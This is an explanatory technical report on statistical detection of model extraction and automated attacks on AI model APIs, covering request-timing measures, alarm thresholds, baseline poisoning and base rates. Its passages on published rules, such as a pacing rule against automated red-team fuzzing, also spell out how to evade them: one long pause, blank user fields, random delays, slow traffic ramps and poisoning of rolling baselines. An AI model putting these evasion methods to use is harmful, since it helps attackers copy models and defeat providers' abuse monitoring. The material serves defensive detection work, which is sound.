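The corrected score runs from −1 to 1 for any number of gaps above two. With a CV of 2, it is 0.41 for 60 gaps and 1 for five. Kim and Jo tried both scores on 698 million tweets from 5.5 million accounts. The ceiling on B, the uncorrected score, was clear among accounts with few tweets, and the corrected score removed it. Five gaps are still very little evidence, whichever formula the provider uses.

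Waiting for answers also limits burstiness. If an account sends 600 requests in an hour and always waits at least five seconds between them, those waits take up 50 minutes and leave ten for longer pauses. By Kim and Jo's formula for this case, the coefficient of variation (CV) of its gaps can't exceed 4.1. Without the five-second minimum, the limit would be 24.5.

A person's CV also tends to grow the longer the provider watches. Goncalves and Ramasco (2009), in *Towards the characterization of individual users through Web analytics*, studied 53 million requests to Emory University's website. The gaps between one user's visits to the same page followed a power law, with a gap's frequency inversely proportional to its length. The average gap is not stable under this law, because a longer gap can always occur and change it. The CV would be about 1.8 if gaps ranged from one second to an hour,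 and about 2.5 if they ranged from one second to a month. The provider should therefore compare accounts over equal periods.

### The order of the gaps

Suppose a script sends a question, sends a second request ten seconds later to check the answer, and then waits 110 seconds before repeating the cycle. The gaps between its requests alternate between 10 and 110 seconds. Their mean is 60 seconds and their coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.83, close to the value of 1 expected for randomly timed requests, even though each gap can be predicted from the one before.

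The memory coefficient, which is the correlation between each gap and the next, detects this pattern. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) lists it among the standard measures, since neither the distribution of gaps nor B depends on the order of the gaps. The coefficient is −1 for the alternating script. If the three short gaps all came before the three long ones, it would be 0.67 and the CV would still be 0.83. Goh and Barabási found strong burstiness but little memory in several records of human activity, including emails, phone calls and library loans. A large positive or negative coefficient would therefore be unusual for a person.

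The coefficient only compares neighbouring gaps, so it can be close to zero even when the gaps follow a regular, longer cycle. The typical coding agent from *TraceLab* has eight gaps of 6 seconds, then one of 90. If it repeated this cycle exactly, the coefficient would be only about −0.13.

Entropy can detect longer patterns. The provider sorts the gaps into ranges, or bins, and calculates

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

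where p is the share of gaps in each bin. With five equally common bins, H is 2.32 bits. If all the gaps fall into one bin, as they might for the script on a timer, H is zero. The alternating script uses two bins equally, so its entropy is 1 bit.

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next gap is once the previous ones are known. It is zero for the alternating script, and also for the coding agent's cycle if the calculation looks back over eight gaps. Looking back that far is unreliable in short logs. Even for sequences of four gaps, five bins allow 625 possibilities. If the timing were random, most sequences in a log of 100 gaps would appear only once, and the last gap in each would seem perfectly predictable from the ones before it.

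In *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues (2011) correct the conditional entropy by adding the ordinary entropy multiplied by the share of sequences that appear only once. They calculate the corrected value for several sequence lengths and keep the lowest.

### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares all of an account's gaps with a reference distribution. For every length of time s, it takes the share of observed gaps that are no longer than s and the share that the reference predicts. The result, D, is the largest difference between the two:

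D = max |F_observed(s) − F_reference(s)|

In a Poisson process with a mean gap of 60 seconds, 63% of gaps are shorter than the mean. If every gap lasted exactly 60 seconds, none would be shorter, so D would be 0.63. The script's gaps vary a little, which lowers its D to about 0.58. That is still well above 1.36 / √60, or 0.18, which D would exceed only 5% of the time for 60 gaps from a true Poisson process.

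The person would fail this test too. If their gaps followed a Gamma distribution with a CV of 2, about 49% would be under ten seconds, compared with 15% for a Poisson process, so D would be at least 0.34. The provider therefore has to check the direction of the difference as well as its size, because the script has fewer short gaps than a Poisson process would produce and the person has more.

The critical value of 0.18 is also correct only if the provider chose the reference mean before seeing the data. Suppose an account's true mean gap is 60 seconds, but this hour's gaps happen to average 66. A provider that calculates the mean from those gaps will compare them with an exponential distribution that also averages 66, so D tends to be smaller than it would be against the true distribution. If the provider kept the critical value at 0.18, far fewer than 5% of Poisson accounts would exceed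 it, and some accounts with unusual timing would pass. The version of the test that estimates the mean from the data is called the Lilliefors test, and its critical value for 60 gaps is about 0.14.

As with Weiß's chart, an account's own past is usually a more useful reference than a Poisson process. A billing system with very even gaps would fail the exponential test every hour, but it would match its own history. The provider can compare the account's new gaps with its old ones directly, without estimating a mean. With 60 new gaps and 600 old ones, the 5% limit for D is again about 0.18.

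With 100,000 gaps in each set, however, the limit would be only 0.006, and a trivial change such as a slightly faster server could raise D above it. For busy accounts, the size of D is more useful than its statistical significance. Persistent busy periods cause extra false alarms, as they do with control charts. Because the test ignores the order of the gaps, it can't distinguish the alternating script from one that uses the same gaps in random order.

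### A published pacing rule

*OpenAI - Automated red-team / fuzzing pacing fingerprint* (Alonso, 2026), a rule published in June, applies some of these ideas to a log of requests to OpenAI's chat models. It targets software that automatically attacks a model with large numbers of test prompts. Once an hour, the rule sorts each user's requests by time and calculates the gaps between them. It raises an alarm if a user has made at least 30 requests and the gaps have a median under 2 seconds and a standard deviation under 0.5 seconds.

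The rule discards each user's first request, which has no gap before it, so it takes 31 requests to raise an alarm, or about a minute of activity if they are just under two seconds apart. The rule also skips requests with an empty user field. If callers can leave that field blank, they can avoid the rule.

A single pause is also enough to avoid the alarm. If one of an account's n gaps is x seconds longer than the others, which are all equal, the standard deviation is x / √n. An attacker who sent about 3,600 requests, one a second for almost the whole hour, could avoid the alarm by stopping once for 32 seconds.

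The rule limits the standard deviation in seconds, not relative to the mean, so it can also flag irregular traffic. Suppose a company sends all its customers' questions under one user name, and they arrive as a Poisson process at three a second. The median gap is 0.23 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the rule raises an alarm even though the CV is 1. Our script on a 60-second timer has a CV of only 0.05, but it is much too slow to trigger the rule.

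Many honest jobs would also meet all three conditions. A shop might have a model label thousands of customer reviews one after another, with each one-word answer taking about the same time. A developer might run a fixed list of short questions through a chatbot before releasing it. *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft*, a separate detection rule from the security company Elastic, lists automated scripts and internal model testing as possible causes of false alarms, and recommends exceptions for known scripts and authorised staff.

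Another approach is to count how often the most common gap occurs. Patil (2019), in *Detect Network beaconing via Intra-Request time delta patterns in Azure Sentinel*, uses this to look for infected computers that contact an attacker's server at regular intervals. Patil's query ignores gaps of ten seconds or less and raises an alarm when more than 80% of the remaining gaps in an hour are the same to the nearest second. In Patil's example, 222 of 243 gaps lasted 14 seconds.

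One long pause barely changes this percentage, so it would not hide the pattern as it does in Alonso's rule, but small variations in the gaps do hide it. If the gaps of the script on a 60-second timer followed a normal distribution, only about 13% would share the most common whole number of seconds. Patil acknowledges that attackers can add random delays to hide the pattern.

### Can timing distinguish programs from people?

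Gianvecchio and colleagues tested their entropy measures on Yahoo! chat rooms, where chat bots posted spam. They collected 1,440 hours of conversation from 2007 and read it to label each participant as a bot or a person. In 2008 they added 64 hours of logs from a more advanced bot. Each test used 100 messages, and they set the cutoffs so that about 1% of the people in the training data would be wrongly flagged as bots.

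| Sender | What sets the timing | Detected by entropy of gaps | Detected by corrected conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic bots | fixed timer | 100% | 100% |
| Replay bots | fixed timer | 100% | 100% |
| Random bots, August | random timer | 100% | 72% |
| Random bots, November | random timer | 100% | 100% |
| Responder bots | other people's messages | 3% | 13% |
| Advanced responder bots | other people's messages | 0% | 4% |

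False alarms were rare in the earlier *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, which used the 2007 logs. One of the two timing tests wrongly flagged 7 of 1,713 samples from people, and the other wrongly flagged 11.

Adding some randomness to a program's timing doesn't make it look human. Some of the random bots chose each delay uniformly at random between 45 and 125 seconds, which gives a coefficient of variation (CV) of only 0.27. People's gaps had a heavy tail, with many short ones and a few very long ones. A bot's author could have copied that distribution, but the responder bots more easily produced gaps similar to those of the people around them by posting only when someone else's message contained certain words.

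Collecting 100 messages also takes time. An account that sent six requests a day, the average for the requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed to Claude, would take more than two weeks to send that many.

In one web archive, however, the gaps between requests varied more for robots than for people. In *Access Patterns for Robots and Humans in Web Archives*, AlNoamany, Weigle and Nelson (2013) calculated the standard deviation of the gaps in each visit to the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The median was 37 seconds for robots and 11 for people. The robots were also slower, with a median average gap of 40 seconds compared with 19. Dividing the median standard deviation by the median average gap gives roughly 0.93 for robots and 0.58 for people, so the robots' gaps were probably more irregular even relative to their speed.

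The way AlNoamany and colleagues prepared the data may explain part of this. They started a new visit after any gap of more than ten minutes, which removed the long absences that make human traffic bursty. Their labels were also uncertain. Most visits counted as robots because they loaded fewer than one image for every ten pages. Many visits had only three or four requests, too few for a reliable standard deviation. Still, a provider that splits its logs into short sessions would face the same problems.

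In *Web Robot Detection in Academic Publishing*, Lagopoulos, Tsoumakas and Papadopoulos (2017) expected the gaps between requests to vary more for people than for robots, because readers spend longer on interesting articles. They ranked 18 features of visits to a publisher's website by how well each separated people from robots. The standard deviation of the gaps came 12th in one statistical test and seventh in another. In the first test, four of the top five features described the topics of the pages.

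The results therefore depend on what the programs do. A spam bot on a timer has very even gaps. A robot that fetches archived pages may have to wait for a slow server or its next task, so its gaps will vary.

### Delays, retries and parallel workers

The provider records when a request arrives, which isn't exactly when the program sent it. The gaps between messages from the periodic chat bots could vary by several seconds, which Gianvecchio and colleagues attribute to network congestion, a slow chat server or an overloaded computer running the bot.

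Variable delays distort the gaps between requests most when a program sends them quickly. If each request's delay varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the gaps from a perfect timer will have a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds. That gives a coefficient of variation of 0.005 for a 60-second timer but 0.28 for a one-second timer. A late request also makes the gap before it longer and the gap after it shorter, so successive gaps have a correlation of −0.5. A provider could use this correlation to recognise a timer even when its gaps are noisy.

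Many programs send each request when the previous answer arrives, not on a timer. A script that collects worked solutions to maths problems might wait five seconds for one answer and a minute for the next. If its gaps were spread evenly over that range, their coefficient of variation (CV) would be 0.49. Extraction for distillation often involves long answers like these, so it may look less regular than a harmless job like labelling reviews.

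Failed requests also make gaps more irregular. Suppose a script sends a request exactly every 60 seconds and one request fails. The script retries after 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, then returns to its schedule. This raises the CV for the hour from 0 to 0.24. The provider can remove most of this effect by excluding retries, which is a good reason to record whether each request succeeded.

Requests from parallel workers are harder to separate. If five copies of a script share an account, each sending one request every five minutes from a random starting point, the account averages one request a minute. But the CV of its gaps will typically be about 0.8, or about 0.9 with ten copies. The gaps repeat in a cycle as long as the copies keep their schedules, so entropy could reveal them. If each copy waits for answers of varying length, the cycle disappears.

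The provider may do better by counting parallel conversations directly. One part of KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a companion rule for Microsoft's office assistant, selects users with at least ten different conversation threads in ten minutes.

### Activity around the clock

Programs can run around the clock, so an account's active hours may reveal automation when individual gaps don't. Hoetzlein (2025) used this idea in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LogRip* to protect the website of a small water-testing organisation in New York State. The site received over 150,000 page requests in 20 days, and Hoetzlein estimated that 80 to 95% came from automated crawlers. Most requests stayed within rate limits.

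Hoetzlein's program, Logrip, takes the time between an address's first and last request of the day and subtracts the longest gap. By default it blocks an address if the result exceeds six hours, or if the address is active for more than five days in a row with a daily result above four hours. It applies similar tests to groups of neighbouring addresses. Together with limits on request counts, these rules would have removed 94% of the traffic. That fits Hoetzlein's estimate, but the estimate came from plots of the same log, so the match doesn't show how many real visitors the program would have blocked.

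This test can detect slow programs that rate limits miss. An account that sent 13 evenly spaced requests a day, the average in Xiaomi's alleged campaign, would score about 20 hours. But a person who asked a chatbot one question each at 8 a.m., noon, 6 p.m. and 11 p.m. would score nine hours and also fail. A provider would need to require more requests before applying the test to individual customers.

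### Automation and intent

Hoetzlein deliberately ignored whether the crawlers were harmless or malicious. The organisation's data was public and it offered tools for downloading it in bulk, but the crawlers were slowing the site down for everyone else. Blocking automated traffic solved that problem whatever the crawlers were for. A company that sells access to a model through an API can't do the same, because many of its customers pay to send automated requests.

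Regular timing often has a harmless cause. The 14-second gaps in Patil's example came from traffic to LogMeIn, which sells remote-access software, and Patil notes that this could be legitimate use or an unauthorised installation. Software updates produce similar patterns. *BOTracle* (Kadel, See and colleagues, 2024) treats evenly spaced requests to a shopping website as a sign of automation, such as a program that checks the site every hour.

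Attack requests may not come at regular intervals. Goncalves and Ramasco found that most automatic processes in the Emory logs had a clear, regular frequency, but intentional attacks did not. They identified the attacks by their huge volume of requests in short periods. A detector that searched only for even gaps would have missed these attacks, though it would have found the update programs.

Automation is stronger evidence of bad intent when fewer honest users automate. The bots that Gianvecchio and colleagues found in chat rooms were all posting spam, spreading malware or doing something similar, so detecting a bot there was almost the same as detecting abuse. Suppose 90% of extraction accounts use scripts. On a consumer chat service where only 1% of honest accounts do, learning that an account is automated multiplies the odds of extraction by 90. On an API where 90% of honest accounts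 also use scripts, it doesn't change the odds.

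## How is the threshold set from past traffic?

A provider has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm, whether it scores request counts, moving averages or gaps between requests. The control limits described earlier came from formulas that assume counts follow a Poisson or normal distribution. Few real accounts fit either distribution, so the provider needs another way to set this threshold.

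Suppose an account averages 100 requests an hour, with many quiet hours and a few very busy ones. If its hourly counts roughly follow an exponential distribution, the share of hours with more than x requests is e^(−x/100). A provider that accepts one false alarm per 1,000 hours should then set the threshold at 691 requests, because e^(−6.91) is about 0.001. But the provider doesn't know the distribution and has to choose a threshold using only a log of past counts. There are four common ways to do this.

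| Method | Threshold | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | a number c, chosen by hand | harmless accounts stay below c |
| Standard deviation | mean + k × standard deviation | counts follow a known distribution, usually the normal |
| Quantile | the count that a share q of past windows exceeded | the log is long enough, and traffic doesn't change |
| Tail model | t + (σ / γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1) | the highest counts follow a particular curve, and traffic doesn't change |

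Here q is the share of harmless windows the provider is willing to flag (0.001 in the example). A later part of this section explains the other symbols in the tail model.

### A fixed count

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) is a detection rule for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that runs AI models. Every ten minutes, it counts the successful calls that each user or program made to each model in the past hour. It raises an alarm when a count reaches 500.

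The rule targets membership inference, the search for training records described earlier. The attack takes hundreds or thousands of similar queries that look harmless, so content filters don't help. The rule needs no history and no access to the prompts.

Elastic warns that a fixed threshold "only catches the loud variant" of the attack. If the threshold is 500 calls an hour, someone who makes 499 every hour can send almost 12,000 a day without triggering an alarm. On the busiest day of Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude, the average account made only about 36 calls an hour. The rule can also miss 500 calls in an hour if they are evenly spaced from 09:05 to 10:05 and it runs at 10:00 and 10:10. Each run then covers only 55 of those minutes and counts about 458 calls.

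The example account would reach 500 in 0.7% of its hours, or about five false alarms a month. Elastic says agents, chat applications, evaluations and load tests will exceed any fixed threshold, and recommends tuning the number to each deployment. The 29 largest clients in the Alibaba log averaged about 550 requests a minute, so they would trigger the rule every time it ran.

In *Announcing API Abuse Detection*, Solomon and Vissers argue for a separate threshold for each function of an API. A sports fan's app might request the latest score 150 times a minute, but 150 attempts to reset a password in that time would suggest someone was trying to take over accounts.

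### A multiple of the standard deviation

The control limits described earlier use 3 for this multiple, k. About 0.13% of windows would exceed such a limit if counts followed a normal distribution.

The example account's standard deviation is also 100, so its threshold would be 400. The account exceeds that in 1.8% of hours, so the provider would get 13 false alarms a month instead of the expected one or so.

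A provider can avoid assuming a distribution by using a form of Chebyshev's inequality. Whatever the distribution, at most 1 / (1 + k²) of windows can be k or more standard deviations above the mean. For k = 3 this bound is 10%, which is too weak to be useful. To guarantee 0.1%, the provider would need a k of about 32 and a threshold of about 3,260, so an attacker could send over 30 times the account's usual traffic without triggering an alarm.

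### A quantile of past windows

The provider can instead sort the past counts and set the threshold at the count that only a share q of them exceeded. This works for any distribution, as long as new harmless traffic resembles the old.

The choice of q depends on how many alarms the provider can handle. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026), a study of buses in Brazil, set its threshold at the 95th percentile of anomaly scores. This gave about 57 alerts a day, which an operator could review. The threshold didn't mean that 5% of trips had something wrong with them.

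Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, uses past traffic similarly. According to its *Volumetric Abuse Detection*, Cloudflare counts each session's requests in ten-minute periods over seven days, then recommends one limit per session for each function of the API. It shows the customer the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, but advises against using any one of them as the limit because outliers may cause false alarms. The recommended limit accounts for variation across all sessions, so the method is only partly based on quantiles, but Cloudflare doesn't give the formula.

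The warning about percentiles makes sense for traffic with a few very busy customers. The 1% of active periods above the 99th percentile will be spread unevenly across customers, and most may come from the same few sessions, which would hit the limit repeatedly. When Cloudflare has low confidence in a recommendation, it suggests logging violations for a while before blocking anyone.

### Why a month of history is too short

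Thirty days contain 720 hourly windows. If one in 1,000 harmless windows exceeded the true 99.9th percentile, the provider would expect to see 0.72 such windows in that time, and would have a 49% chance of seeing none.

The provider can do no better than to set the threshold at the highest count so far. If windows are independent and traffic doesn't change, the next count is equally likely to hold any rank among all 721 counts, so it has a 1 in 721 chance of being the highest. The provider therefore can't set the false-alarm rate below about 0.14%, and that is only an average. For the example account, the highest count in a month would be between 575 and 883 about 80% of the time. A threshold of 575 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.32%, and a threshold of 883 gives 0.015%, so the rate could vary 20-fold depending on which month the provider used.

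The provider would need 10,000 hours of traffic, or almost 14 months, to see about ten windows above the 99.9th percentile. Few accounts would behave the same way for that long.

Setting a separate threshold for each hour of the week makes the shortage much worse. After 12 weeks, the provider has only 12 counts for, say, Tuesdays at 3 p.m. If it raises an alarm whenever a new count exceeds all 12, one harmless hour in 13 will trigger a false alarm. With 168 hours in a week, that is about 13 false alarms a week for each account.

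But a threshold that ignores the time of day can miss an attack in a quiet hour if it is set high enough for the busiest ones. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the computer systems of a very large company. When an attacker copied out unusual volumes of data and only one log showed it, the detectors missed the theft until Canale added a separate baseline for each combination of user or program, database table and hour. These baselines caught 29 of 39 cases.

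One compromise is to use fewer bins by grouping weekdays together and weekend days together. Twelve weeks then give 60 counts for 3 p.m. on weekdays and 24 for 3 p.m. at weekends. Another is to divide each count by the usual level for that hour of the week, then pool all 2,016 ratios. This assumes that traffic varies by the same proportion at all hours, which fails when counts are low. If requests follow a Poisson process, an hour that averages four requests will get eight or more about 5% of the time, while an hour that averages 100 will almost never get 200.

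More history can also improve the scores themselves. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware detection, increased the harmless training data from 87,000 events to 436,000. This cut false alarms from 3.75% to 1% without making attacks harder to detect. Raising the threshold with the smaller dataset also reduced false alarms to 1%, but it left attacks barely detectable.

The provider should check the false-alarm rate on data that it didn't use to set the threshold, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) does with a separate pool of harmless queries. For request rates, this data should come from later weeks, so that the check includes changes in traffic. Four weeks would not be enough to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even with no alarms in those 672 hours, the true rate could be as high as about 0.45%, at 95% confidence.

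### Modelling only the highest counts

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of events rarer than any on record. After a storm flooded the Dutch coast in 1953, statisticians used it to work out how high the dikes should be. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues adapted the theory to set alarm thresholds in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (2017).

The method first picks a fairly high level t and looks only at the windows above it. For most distributions, if t is high enough, the amount by which a count exceeds t approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

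P(excess > x) = (1 + γx / σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape γ sets how quickly large ones become rare. When γ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential distribution. A positive γ gives a heavier tail, with more very high counts, and a negative γ puts a maximum on the counts.

If N of the n past windows exceeded t, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of q is

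t + (σ / γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)

or t + σ × ln(N / (q × n)) when γ is 0.

Siffer and colleagues set t at the 98th percentile and generally start with about 1,000 windows, which leaves 20 windows above t. For the example account, t would be about 391, with σ = 100 and γ = 0. The threshold is then 391 + 100 × ln(20) = 691, which is the correct value. But the provider has to estimate γ from those 20 windows, and a small error in γ changes the threshold a lot. This table changes only γ.

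| Shape γ | Threshold for one false alarm in 1,000 hours | Threshold for one in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 589 | 657 |
| 0 | 691 | 921 |
| 0.3 | 877 | 1,692 |

With 20 excesses, the estimate of γ has a standard error of about 0.22, so the provider couldn't confidently rule out any of these. The tail model can give an answer where the quantile method can't, but the answer gets less reliable the further it extrapolates beyond the data.

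*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes the trade-off in choosing t. If t is too high, too few windows exceed it to fit the curve, and if it is too low, the fit includes ordinary windows that don't follow the curve. Siffer and colleagues found that the exact value of t mattered little in practice.

If an account sends nothing in most hours, its excesses may all be one, two or three requests, which a smooth curve fits poorly. The formula also assumes that windows are independent. If the 20 busiest hours came from two long afternoons, they contain much less information than 20 separate busy hours.

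The streaming version, SPOT, updates the threshold as each new count arrives. If the count is above the threshold, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the count out of the model. If the count is between t and the threshold, SPOT adds it to the excesses and refits the curve. Lower counts only increase n.

Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on internet traffic, looking for attackers who try to open connections to many machines. They measured the share of packets in each 50-millisecond window that were requests to open a connection. They calibrated SPOT on the last 1,000 windows of one day and ran it on the next day's recording. With q at 0.0001, it detected 86% of malicious flows and wrongly flagged under 4% of harmless ones. This false-positive rate is much higher than q partly because each alarm flagged all the flows in its window, including harmless ones.

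SPOT assumes that the distribution never changes. A variant called DSPOT subtracts a moving average of recent normal values and applies the tail model to what remains. In a test on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the upper limit stayed too high after the signal changed, because DSPOT kept all earlier peaks. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

### Pooling similar accounts

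A provider can get more data by combining accounts. For example, 200 similar accounts produce 144,000 hourly windows in a month, of which about 144 should exceed the 99.9th percentile.

A percentile of all accounts' counts together is a poor threshold if the accounts don't have similar request rates. Suppose 90 accounts average ten requests an hour and ten accounts average 100, all following Poisson processes. The 99th percentile of their combined hourly counts is 113. Each busy account would exceed it in about 9% of its hours, or about twice a day. The other 90 accounts would almost never exceed it, even if their traffic increased fivefold.

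The bus study had this problem. On the worst day in its data, one threshold for all trips flagged only 5.7% of them, hardly more than on an average day. Rescaling each score relative to others on the same bus line raised this to 29.3%. Similarly, a provider could divide each account's counts by that account's usual level before pooling them.

A new account has no usual level, so the provider has to begin with an average from similar accounts and gradually give more weight to the account's own traffic:

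estimate = (d × own average + m × group average) / (d + m)

Here d is the number of days of history, and m is the number of days at which an account's own average and the group average get equal weight. A common choice for m is the variance of daily counts within an account divided by the variance of average daily counts across accounts. If the standard deviations are 30 within an account and 10 across accounts, m is 900 / 100 = 9.

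Suppose the group averages 20 requests a day and a new account averages 50. The estimate for the account is 27.5 after three days and 42.5 after 27 days. This gradual rise eventually gives a customer who needs 50 requests a day a suitable baseline, but prevents someone who starts copying the model on the first day from immediately making that traffic look normal.

### Accounts with no history

On an account's first day, d is zero and the provider has only the group average. Cloudflare's method partly avoids this problem by setting limits for each API function instead of each customer, so it can apply them to a new session immediately. A newly launched function still has no history. Cloudflare previously required at least 50 different sessions within 24 hours before it recommended a limit, and now asks for "sufficient" traffic over seven days.

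An AI provider would probably do well to compare each account with others of the same age and type. New customers often experiment, so their first week of traffic may look odd beside an established business's even if it is typical of new accounts. The provider could also give new accounts a low query cap and raise it as they build a history, which would force an attacker to open more accounts or wait.

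However, campaigns often use new accounts, so last month's new accounts may be a poor model of innocent behaviour. Suppose 5% of them belonged to a distillation campaign, and all of these sent more requests than any honest account. A threshold at the 99th percentile would flag only the top 1% of accounts, which is a fifth of the campaign. The provider should remove banned accounts before calculating the baseline, but any campaign accounts it never caught will remain in the data.

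### Rolling and frozen baselines

A frozen baseline uses one period of history and stays the same until someone replaces it. It becomes less accurate as customers change. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless weeks later flagged 12%. A rolling baseline uses recent history, such as the latest four weeks, so it adjusts to growth in legitimate traffic without manual updates.

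A provider should exclude a window from its rolling baseline only if an analyst believes it was part of an attack. Most windows that raise an alarm may be harmless, and excluding those lowers the threshold with each update. Suppose a provider sets its threshold each month at the 99th percentile of the previous month's unflagged windows. The first threshold flags 1% of harmless windows. The next is the 99th percentile of the remaining 99%, so it flags about 2%, and by the twelfth month the threshold flags 11%.

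An attacker can also slowly raise a threshold that is based on a rolling average. Suppose the alarm goes off when an account's weekly total is 50% above its average for the previous four weeks. An attacker who increases traffic by 15% a week will always be about 40% above that average. After 26 weeks, the account will be sending 38 times as many requests as at the start without having set off the alarm.

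An attacker can supply some of the data that a detector learns from, so that a later attack looks normal. Security researchers call this poisoning. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied it in a detector for unusual traffic on a large network. Each week the detector learned from the previous week's traffic, after discarding anything it had flagged. In simulations, an attacker who added enough traffic to raise the average on the targeted links by 5% a week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks, up from about 4%.

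### How memory affects poisoning

A detector that uses a longer history of traffic takes longer to poison. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses detectors that raise an alarm when a new point is more than a fixed distance r from the average of earlier points. The attacker's best strategy is to place every point just inside this limit.

If the average always covers n points, each attack point moves it by r / n, so moving it by D times the distance r takes D × n points. If the detector keeps all its history, the number of points grows from n and each new one has less effect, so the attacker needs about n × (e^D − 1) points. With 1,000 hourly windows and D = 5, the attack takes 5,000 hours (about seven months) against the rolling average and almost 17 years against the average that keeps all its history.

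But an average over all past traffic will take years to adjust when a customer's business grows. Kloft and Laskov found that a rolling detector can be safe if the attacker controls only a limited share of the data. For example, if 5% of the points come from the attacker and legitimate traffic keeps pulling the average back, the attacker can shift it by only about 5% of r.

Pooled baselines are harder for an attacker to manipulate than an account's own baseline, because whoever controls an account supplies all the data for its baseline. Pooling doesn't solve the problem if a campaign makes up much of the pool, though. Khilar found that a campaign that grew slowly during the calibration weeks reduced the detection rate of every detector tested.

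### Defences against poisoning

Rubinstein and colleagues made their detector much harder to poison by replacing means with medians, the remedy for spikes described earlier. They also based the threshold on a distribution with a heavier tail than the normal. A median would not protect an individual account against the 15% weekly increase, because after a few weeks every count in the baseline would be high.

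A simple defence against slow increases is to compare the rolling baseline with a frozen copy from six months ago. The provider would still use the rolling baseline for daily alarms, but the comparison would make the attacker's 38-fold increase obvious. A successful startup might grow as quickly, so an analyst would have to find out whether the customer had a legitimate reason for the increase.

The provider can also limit how fast a threshold may rise without approval. With a limit of 10% a month, the threshold could rise by at most 77% in six months. An honest customer whose traffic suddenly doubled would wait more than seven months for a threshold twice as high, unless an analyst approved the increase.

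Audits test whether new data makes the detector worse. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes an audit for a spam filter. The method trained the filter with and without each new email, compared the results on other emails, and rejected the new email if adding it did too much harm. It rejected every email in an attack that used huge lists of dictionary words to make the filter block legitimate messages. When attackers wanted the filter to block one particular future email, it rejected only 7 to 25% of their messages. It also rejected about 3% of harmless training emails.

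A provider could run a similar audit by replaying traffic from past extraction campaigns against each proposed baseline and checking that the alarm still goes off. It should compare each proposed baseline with the frozen reference copy, because a slow increase changes the baseline so little in one week that a test against the previous week's version would probably pass every time.

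## How often is an alarm a real attack?

Even with a well-chosen threshold, most alarms can be false, because nearly all accounts are harmless. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and 50 of them are extracting its model. A detector that catches 90% of attackers flags 45 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,950 harmless accounts. Of the roughly 1,045 alarms, 45 are real attacks, a precision of about 4%.

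If the provider cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, false alarms fall to about 100 and precision rises to 31%, so more than two-thirds of the flagged customers are still innocent.

### Bayes' rule

Let b be the base rate (the share of accounts that are hostile), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. A randomly chosen account has a probability b × d of being hostile and raising an alarm, and a probability (1 − b) × f of being harmless and raising one. All alarms come from these two groups, so

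precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule. It is often easier to use with odds:

odds after an alarm = (b / (1 − b)) × (d / f)

In the example, the odds that an account is hostile start at 1 to 1,999. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, an alarm multiplies those odds by 90, to about 1 to 22. If the rate is 0.1%, an alarm multiplies them by 900, to about 1 to 2.2.

A better detection rate barely improves precision. Even if the detector caught all 50 attackers, a 1% false-alarm rate would keep precision below 5%. The provider would need a false-alarm rate of 0.045% to reach 50% precision while catching 45 of them. The base rate, which the provider rarely knows, matters as much as the false-alarm rate. With 500 hostile accounts instead of 50, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 31%, so an alarm is more likely to be a real attack during a large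 campaign than after one.

People tend to overlook the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught both would still need a false-alarm rate of 0.001% to reach a precision of 66%. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be 100 false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%. The few published false-alarm rates for anomaly detectors were at least ten times higher than the 0.001% Axelsson considered necessary.

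Staff may stop paying attention well before precision gets that low. Axelsson cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. There were no such experiments with security staff. Axelsson also mentions old advice that burglars should break in during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Someone copying a model might similarly choose the day of a new release.

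An unflagged account is almost always harmless, mainly because hostile accounts are rare. In the example with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, five hostile accounts remain among nearly 99,900 unflagged ones, so 99.995% of unflagged accounts are harmless. Among all accounts, flagged or not, the share is already 99.95%.

### Testing every hour

So far, the detector has tested each account once. If it tests all 100,000 accounts every hour with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it produces 2,400 false alarms a day. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take 800 hours, so the provider would need 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

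If these alarms were independent, the detector would flag about 2,370 harmless accounts a day, and about half of all harmless accounts at least once a month. Even if it caught all 50 attackers, only 2% of the accounts it flagged that day would be hostile. But many of the false alarms would probably come from the same busy accounts, so fewer customers would be flagged, but each more often.

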